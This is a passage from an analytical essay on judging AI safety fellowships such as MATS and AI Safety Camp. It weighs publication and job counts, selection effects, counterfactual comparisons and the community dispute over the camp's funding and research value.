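| First published after the camp (21 of 101) | 20.8% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| Called the camp pivotal (4 of 24) | 16.7% | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Plausibly changed course (8 of 101) | 7.9% | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Pivotal, with silence as "no" (4 of 249) | 1.6% | $37,400 | $187,000 |

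The range of $12,000–30,000 is much narrower than the evidence allows. Even if Arb classified all 101 people correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.9% rate would be roughly 4% to 15%. The dollar range also combines the low budget with the low rate and the high budget with the high rate, on the assumption that a better-funded camp changes more careers. That is plausible, because the camp's lowest budget didn't cover stipends or continuous support for teams, but Arb didn't test it.

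A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Someone who applies to a research camp without having published is often already trying to enter the field, and might have published a year later without the camp. That would make the 7.9% figure too high. The filter could also make it too low, since it would exclude an experienced machine learning researcher who moved into safety because of the camp. Arb acknowledged that participants were already interested in AI safety and might not have needed the camp. Holton had expected nearly all of them to be heading into the field anyway, but found several clear exceptions.

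Arb compared its cost estimate with grants for people learning AI safety skills, which averaged $53,000 a year, and concluded that the camp was at least as cheap. But Arb noted that training more people won't produce more research if the money to pay researchers is scarcer than the researchers themselves.

### What MATS alumni say about its effect

Arb looked for similar estimates for MATS and found none. MATS reported that 78% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 68% of the 72 respondents had published anything, so the 78% is presumably a share of those who had, which would be about 38 people. The figure also combines two very different answers. An alumnus who is almost sure they would have published anyway could still honestly choose "possibly".

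In the survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, 14% thought it had done so by one to six months, and 8% thought it had made their publication "much" better, so MATS may speed up or improve work that would have happened in some form. A count of papers doesn't measure that. Thirty percent of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people who are that committed might have found another way to do research.

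The 2025 survey's publication figures don't show the bias towards successful alumni that MATS warned about. Among respondents from cohorts 6.0 to 8.1, 51 of 86 (59%) reported a publication, compared with 170 of 244 (70%) in the tracker behind the per-cohort table. The survey figure may be too low, because the tracker is newer and the analyst counted unanswered questions as "no". Bias could still affect the survey's answers about jobs or alumni's opinions of MATS, and nobody can check those opinions against a tracker.

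Alumni also reported how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Better skills can add to the total amount of good research, but a stronger CV may only help an alumnus get a job that an equally able applicant would otherwise have taken. In that case the programme's jobs figure would rise without much changing for the field.

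### Selection

MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or about 5%. People selected this strictly would probably publish more than most applicants even without MATS. In Cohort 6, 57 of the 75 fellows published. If 45 of them (an invented figure) would have published anyway, MATS would account for only 12 of the 57. No programme has published the real number.

The 2026 admissions analysis gives some evidence that selection matters. MATS built a model to predict which fellows would later publish, using information from their applications such as education, experience and a coding test. Its AUC was 0.72 to 0.78, depending on the cohort. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen fellow who published than to a randomly chosen fellow who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The analyst tested the model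 on the same fellows used to build it, which makes it look better than it is. The samples were also small. For cohort 6.0, which had 42 fellows, the 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.54 to 0.88.

Fellows' later publishing depends partly on traits they had when they applied. In the two cohorts with scores from a central review, the strongest predictor was the score for past publications. A simple comparison between fellows and rejected applicants would therefore be unfair, because MATS selects for some of the same traits that predict publication. This analysis can't show how much the programme added, because everyone in it had attended MATS.

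### Comparisons that would identify the effect

A fairer comparison would be between applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed out. The two groups should be nearly alike, so any later difference would mostly be due to the programme. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design when a score decides who gets in.

For summer 2026, MATS ranked applicants by a composite score and let about the top 600 apply to individual mentors. Mentors almost never picked applicants from the bottom of that 600, so people just above the cutoff were hardly more likely to become fellows than people just below it. Comparing the two groups would therefore show almost nothing about the fellowship's effect.

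The mentors' rankings allow a more promising comparison. Each mentor or group of mentors ranked its applicants, the highest-ranked got offers, and about 63 others went on a waitlist. MATS could compare the last people to get offers with the first people on the same mentor's waitlist. Selection near that cutoff seems to involve a good deal of luck, since application data explained only about 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort.

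One cohort would be too small for a precise answer. With 60 people in each group, about half of whom published, the margin of error on the difference would be around 18 percentage points. Pooling four such cohorts would halve it. MATS would also need to count people in their original group even if they got a place later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 applicants for summer 2026, about 26%, had applied before, but the form didn't ask when. Other people on the waitlist would join a different fellowship, so the result would measure the gain from MATS over the next-best option. That may be more useful for a funder choosing between programmes.

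A lottery would give an even better comparison. If a mentor considers four applicants equally good and has two places, drawing names takes little effort and makes the accepted and rejected applicants comparable by design. Either method would measure the effect on borderline applicants, who might gain more or less than the strongest fellows.

None of the four programmes appears to have published a comparison of either kind. MATS is the best placed to publish one, because it has rankings, a waitlist and a publication tracker, but the tracker covers only people MATS admitted. Papers and most jobs are public, so MATS could also look up its waitlisted applicants.

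## Do these counts track research that matters?

### The case for counting papers

Other researchers can criticise a published paper's method, repeat its experiments or build on its results, which a poster at the end of a cohort rarely allows. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has defended peer review as a basic check that work is novel, clearly written and above some minimum quality. In the NeurIPS experiments, peer review was noisy but far better than random.

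Papers also help newcomers get hired. When MATS's winter 2023–24 programme ended, more than 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Many safety organisations have too few senior staff to train juniors, so they look for people who need little supervision, and a paper is evidence that someone can work that way. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* lists giving employers an "honest signal" of research skill as one purpose of the camp, separate from producing useful research. A paper on an unimportant question can still be a good signal of skill.

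Counting also takes much less time than assessing the research. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), and gave that as one reason for calling the review shallow. At that pace, one reader would need about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks, to review the roughly 220 papers that MATS reports.

### Legible work and important work

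Even a perfect measure of how well a team carried out a project wouldn't show whether the project was worth doing. LASR Labs tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects "can differ enormously in how much they matter", and that choosing the question is often the decision with the most leverage. Yet the research results it advertises are acceptances and awards, which mostly reflect execution.

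Some important work is also hard to turn into a paper. Arb's reviewers went through every arXiv paper on alignment and every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. They tried to include early-stage work that outsiders would struggle to assess, but admitted that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write papers about. Anyone who evaluates a fellowship by its public outputs will miss the same kind of work.

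The bias may also affect whom fellowships select. According to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, strong experimentalists are easier to identify and develop than strong conceptual thinkers, who need long immersion in the field's debates. A fellowship under pressure to produce papers would therefore have a reason to prefer experimentalists, and questions that a team can answer in three months. None of the four programmes has published data showing whether this happens.

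Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, goes further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which is different from whether work on it is easy to judge by its venue. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand looks unsolved, so solving that problem removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time for the problems they don't understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or negative expected value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Researchers and funders are also likely to overlook obscure problems.

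Dai thought of this argument after the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had repeatedly called for more philosophers in the field but felt uneasy at the news, and concluded that the unease was about which problems Carlsmith would work on.

Several replies disputed the assumption that leaders would wait. One commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". If companies release systems with obvious flaws anyway, fixing a flaw makes the system safer without bringing its release forward. Another commenter argued that the best time to work on a danger is once it is legible, because researchers can then test solutions by experiment. Dai also anticipated alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that solving legible problems can build the skills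 and knowledge needed for less legible ones.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, shared Dai's conclusion for a different reason. Wentworth thinks people often solve legible problems in ways that make obscure ones worse, and gave training on human ratings as the main example.

Readers also complained that the post had no examples of illegible problems. One warned that it could draw scarce talent away from urgent work and into "fruitless navel-gazing". Dai replied that most people would dismiss any example as not a real problem, but later published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. A weakness of the whole idea is that outsiders may be unable to tell an important obscure problem from an unimportant one.

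The objection to paper counts holds even if Dai's full argument is wrong. That argument implies that a programme could publish more and do more harm. Even if the critics are right that papers on legible problems are often valuable, counting them doesn't show which ones are.

### The dispute over AI Safety Camp's funding

In January 2024, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors appealed for donations in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. They were running the ninth edition without funds for it and needed at least $28,000 for a minimal tenth. Part of the shortage was unrelated to the camp's quality, because AI Safety Camp had frozen $255,000 after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a source of its earlier grants, in case it had to return the money.

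Kwa replied that the chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason was more than 30%, and set out a possible case against the camp. MATS was now more prestigious, so the camp probably no longer attracted the best people. Only two of the papers on the camp's list dated from after 2021. One was in a second-tier journal and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop, so neither was at a top conference. Kwa thought this was a poor rate for a programme whose last edition had 52 participants.

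Kwa also objected to Arb's assessment, partly because the camp had commissioned it and partly because it used the number of new researchers as an important measure. Kwa considered impact heavy-tailed and so preferred to measure the total value of the research that recent alumni went on to produce, but did not have time to estimate it.

The camp was defended by a commenter using the name "Laplace", almost certainly the donor and Apollo researcher Lucius Bushnaq, since the commenter had attended the 2022 camp, worked at Apollo and had given the camp €5,000. He pointed out that the list had only eight papers since the first camp in 2018, so the rate had hardly dropped. He argued that if Kwa's colleagues were right that the camp used to be good, the publication record was little evidence that it had got worse. He concluded that paper output "apparently just does not track the effectiveness of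 the program much", and doubted that it tracked the quality of research organisations either.

The numbers support Bushnaq's narrower point. The camp produced six papers in 2018–2021, or 1.5 a year, and two in 2022–2023, or one a year. If papers arrived independently at a steady 1.5 a year, the camp would have two or fewer in a two-year period about 42% of the time. The newest teams also had less time to publish. His broader claim is harder to support because his evidence that the camp was effective came from his own experience and from colleagues who had enjoyed it and stayed in the field.

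Linsefors replied that the list covered only the direct output of camp projects. She argued that most of the camp's value came from training and from what alumni did later, such as Marius Hobbhahn's publications. She agreed that heavy tails matter and said that a lack of very successful alumni would have been "a major strike" against the camp. She was less sure how successful its top alumni would have been without it.

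She also rejected the comparison with MATS. She argued that MATS-style programmes would be the only kind worth running if the most talented people were all that mattered and MATS never rejected anyone worth accepting. She called the second belief "kind of insane", and noted that some camp participants had gone on to MATS. The MATS admissions data support her doubts about selection, since applications only loosely predicted mentors' later ratings. A programme with a lower bar could find some of the exceptional people MATS misses, though nobody knows how many.

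Ellen added that the organisers had never pushed teams towards selective venues, so the papers were what "came out anyway". He would treat papers as a sanity check, and would worry if papers, grants and jobs had all fallen compared with earlier editions.

Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, and another commenter copied his explanation into the thread. He had mostly judged the proposed projects and their leads, probably for the 2023 edition, and found few of them exciting. He considered funding only those few but recommended against a grant. The earlier grants still seemed good to him, but the new project leads seemed much weaker than in past years, so he no longer considered the camp's past record a reliable guide.

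Counts describe people and projects from several years ago, a serious problem that Habryka's approach avoids. But his approach relies heavily on the judge's own view of which research is promising. Linsefors accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a limited downside and an account of how it could reduce AI risk, because she thought the solution might be something nobody had thought of yet. A reviewer looking for promising directions would probably reject many such projects. Bushnaq looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought them no worse on average than those in his own edition, but he and Habryka were probably judging different years.

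The dispute was partly about Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad. Kwa doubted it because Ellen kept sharing essays by Forrest Landry that Kwa was 90% sure were "obvious crankery", but he added that he was not attacking Ellen's character. Linsefors answered that she and Ellen accepted projects separately and that most of the projects were hers. Bushnaq said that Ellen had posted similar material during Bushnaq's own edition, which was still "fantastic".

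### Heavy tails and the next cohort

An invented example shows why Kwa and Bushnaq could look at the same list and disagree. Cohort A writes ten papers worth 1 unit each, while cohort B writes one paper worth 50 units and nine worth nothing.

| Measure | Cohort A | Cohort B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Median value | 1 | 0 | A |
| Total value | 10 | 50 | B |

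Total value is the right measure of what a cohort has already contributed, and B's is much higher than A's. But a funder has to decide about the next cohort. Suppose each of programme B's papers has the same chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worth nothing. One success in ten papers is consistent with a true chance from about 0.25% to 45% (the 95% confidence interval). The expected total for B's next cohort could then range from about 1 to more than 200, compared with 10 for A if A repeats its result.

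B would match A on average if its chance of success were only 2% per paper. Even then, it would have an 18% chance of at least one success among ten papers. With ten such programmes, there would be an 87% chance that at least one had a success. A funder who looks for a programme with a famous paper will therefore probably find one, even if none is better than A. If B's true chance were 10%, its next cohort would have a 35% chance of producing nothing of value.

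Real programmes are harder to predict than this, because mentors, organisers and projects change between cohorts. Pooling many cohorts would reduce the effect of luck on the results, but a funder would learn less about the current programme from the older cohorts.

### Ways to weight papers by quality

The most direct method is to have experts read and score the papers, ideally without knowing the venue and with separate scores for execution and importance. This is slow, and few people can judge work across the whole field. Ellen invited Kwa to assess some of the camp's roughly 50 research outputs, but Kwa lacked the time and the expertise for most of them. Kwa did comment on one, which seemed slightly lower in quality and volume than a comparable project of Kwa's that had taken nine person-weeks. Kwa estimated that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks, but a member of the team guessed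 12 to 15.

Experts also disagree about importance, and their scores can't simply be added up. The tenth good paper on a topic may be worth less than the first, even if a reviewer would give both the same score. When MATS chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered how much each research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and what trusted experts thought of it, but noted that a mentor's value also depends on which other mentors are chosen. About half of that cohort's presentations involved interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and MATS planned to concentrate less heavily on it.

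Mentors know fellows' work better than an outside reviewer does, but they have usually chosen the fellows themselves. MATS mentors thought 77% of the fellows they assessed in that cohort were capable of a first-author paper at a top conference. By May 2026, however, MATS's tracker listed a publication of any kind for only 65% of fellows in cohort 5, apparently the same cohort. The mentors may still have been right, since some fellows could have taken jobs where they don't publish. But mentors' forecasts are much weaker evidence than a check of fellows' later work. The same mentors rated their support for fellows continuing their research at 8.1 out of 10 on average, which leaves little room at the top of the scale to distinguish exceptional people.

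An evaluator can count awards without judging the papers, because a conference or workshop has already done so. But awards are too rare to be useful for comparing small programmes, and the committees may reward technical novelty over relevance to safety. Luck also seems to play a large part in top honours, judging by the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

Another approach is to look for evidence that AI developers use the work, for example in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Arb Research, much of the safety work that OpenAI publishes now appears in these cards. This method would favor techniques that protect real systems over ones that only attract citations. It would miss anything that companies keep private and undervalue theory that takes years to become useful. Dai might also object that developers are most likely to adopt work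 on problems they already understand.

People outside the companies can use research too. AI Safety Camp published a testimonial in which Ariel Gil credits the camp with starting the project that became AI Standards Lab. Gil thinks the EU's AI standards would otherwise be "a lot weaker". To verify that, an evaluator would have to trace particular clauses in the standards back to the Lab's work.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, has modelled the value of training programmes in quality-adjusted research years. The model estimates how many years participants will spend on research, adjusts for their ability and the relevance of their topics, and subtracts what they would have done without the programme. This measure covers training as well as papers, so it fits Linsefors's view of the camp better than a list of publications does.

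Its weakness is that it multiplies several guesses together. In an invented example, a fellow will do five years of research with an ability weight of 0.5 and a relevance weight of 0.8, which makes 2 quality-adjusted years. Without the programme, the fellow would have done four years with the same ability weight but a relevance weight of 0.2, which makes 0.4. The programme's contribution is therefore 1.6 quality-adjusted years. If a second evaluator thinks the fellow's topic matters less and lowers the first relevance weight to 0.4, the contribution falls to 0.6.

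### The value of a job depends on the employer

Job figures have the same problem. AI Safety Camp regards jobs at OpenAI as net negative and is also "seriously concerned" about jobs at other companies trying to build human-level AI. LASR Labs, by contrast, lists OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team among its alumni's destinations as evidence of success.

If a programme has 100 alumni and 80 of them have jobs in AI safety, including 30 at companies that build advanced AI, its placement rate is 80% whatever anyone thinks of those companies. If every job is worth 1, the programme scores 80. If the jobs at those companies are worth nothing, it scores 50, and if each does as much harm as one of the other jobs does good, it scores 20. How these jobs are valued matters little for the camp, which lists only a few of them, but a great deal for Anthropic, whose main job figure is the share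 of fellows it hires.

Part of the case against these jobs comes from Dai. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* wrote that alignment work at AI companies will "almost by definition" be on legible problems, though people with good reasons should be exceptions. Ellen goes further, believing that nobody can make human-level AI safe, so he supports projects that aim to stop its development. Linsefors thinks safe AI is probably possible but that researchers need more time.

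One reply disagreed with Dai, arguing that without Carlsmith's help, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Another reply suggested that someone at Anthropic could make obscure problems legible to colleagues there. Dai called this a good point and hoped Carlsmith would do more of it.

The role matters as well as the employer, because the same AI company may employ both safety researchers and engineers who make models more capable. Clay's rough figures suggest that only a small share of fellowship participants and alumni work at such companies outside the safety teams.

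Jobs outside the companies are disputed too. The camp's list includes two jobs at Pause AI and a founder of Stop AI, groups that campaign against the development of advanced AI. One former participant refused to support a later edition because they thought Ellen's "stop AI" activism probably made the camp harmful overall. If a programme published its alumni's employers and roles, along with the total number of alumni, readers on either side could decide for themselves how much each job should count.
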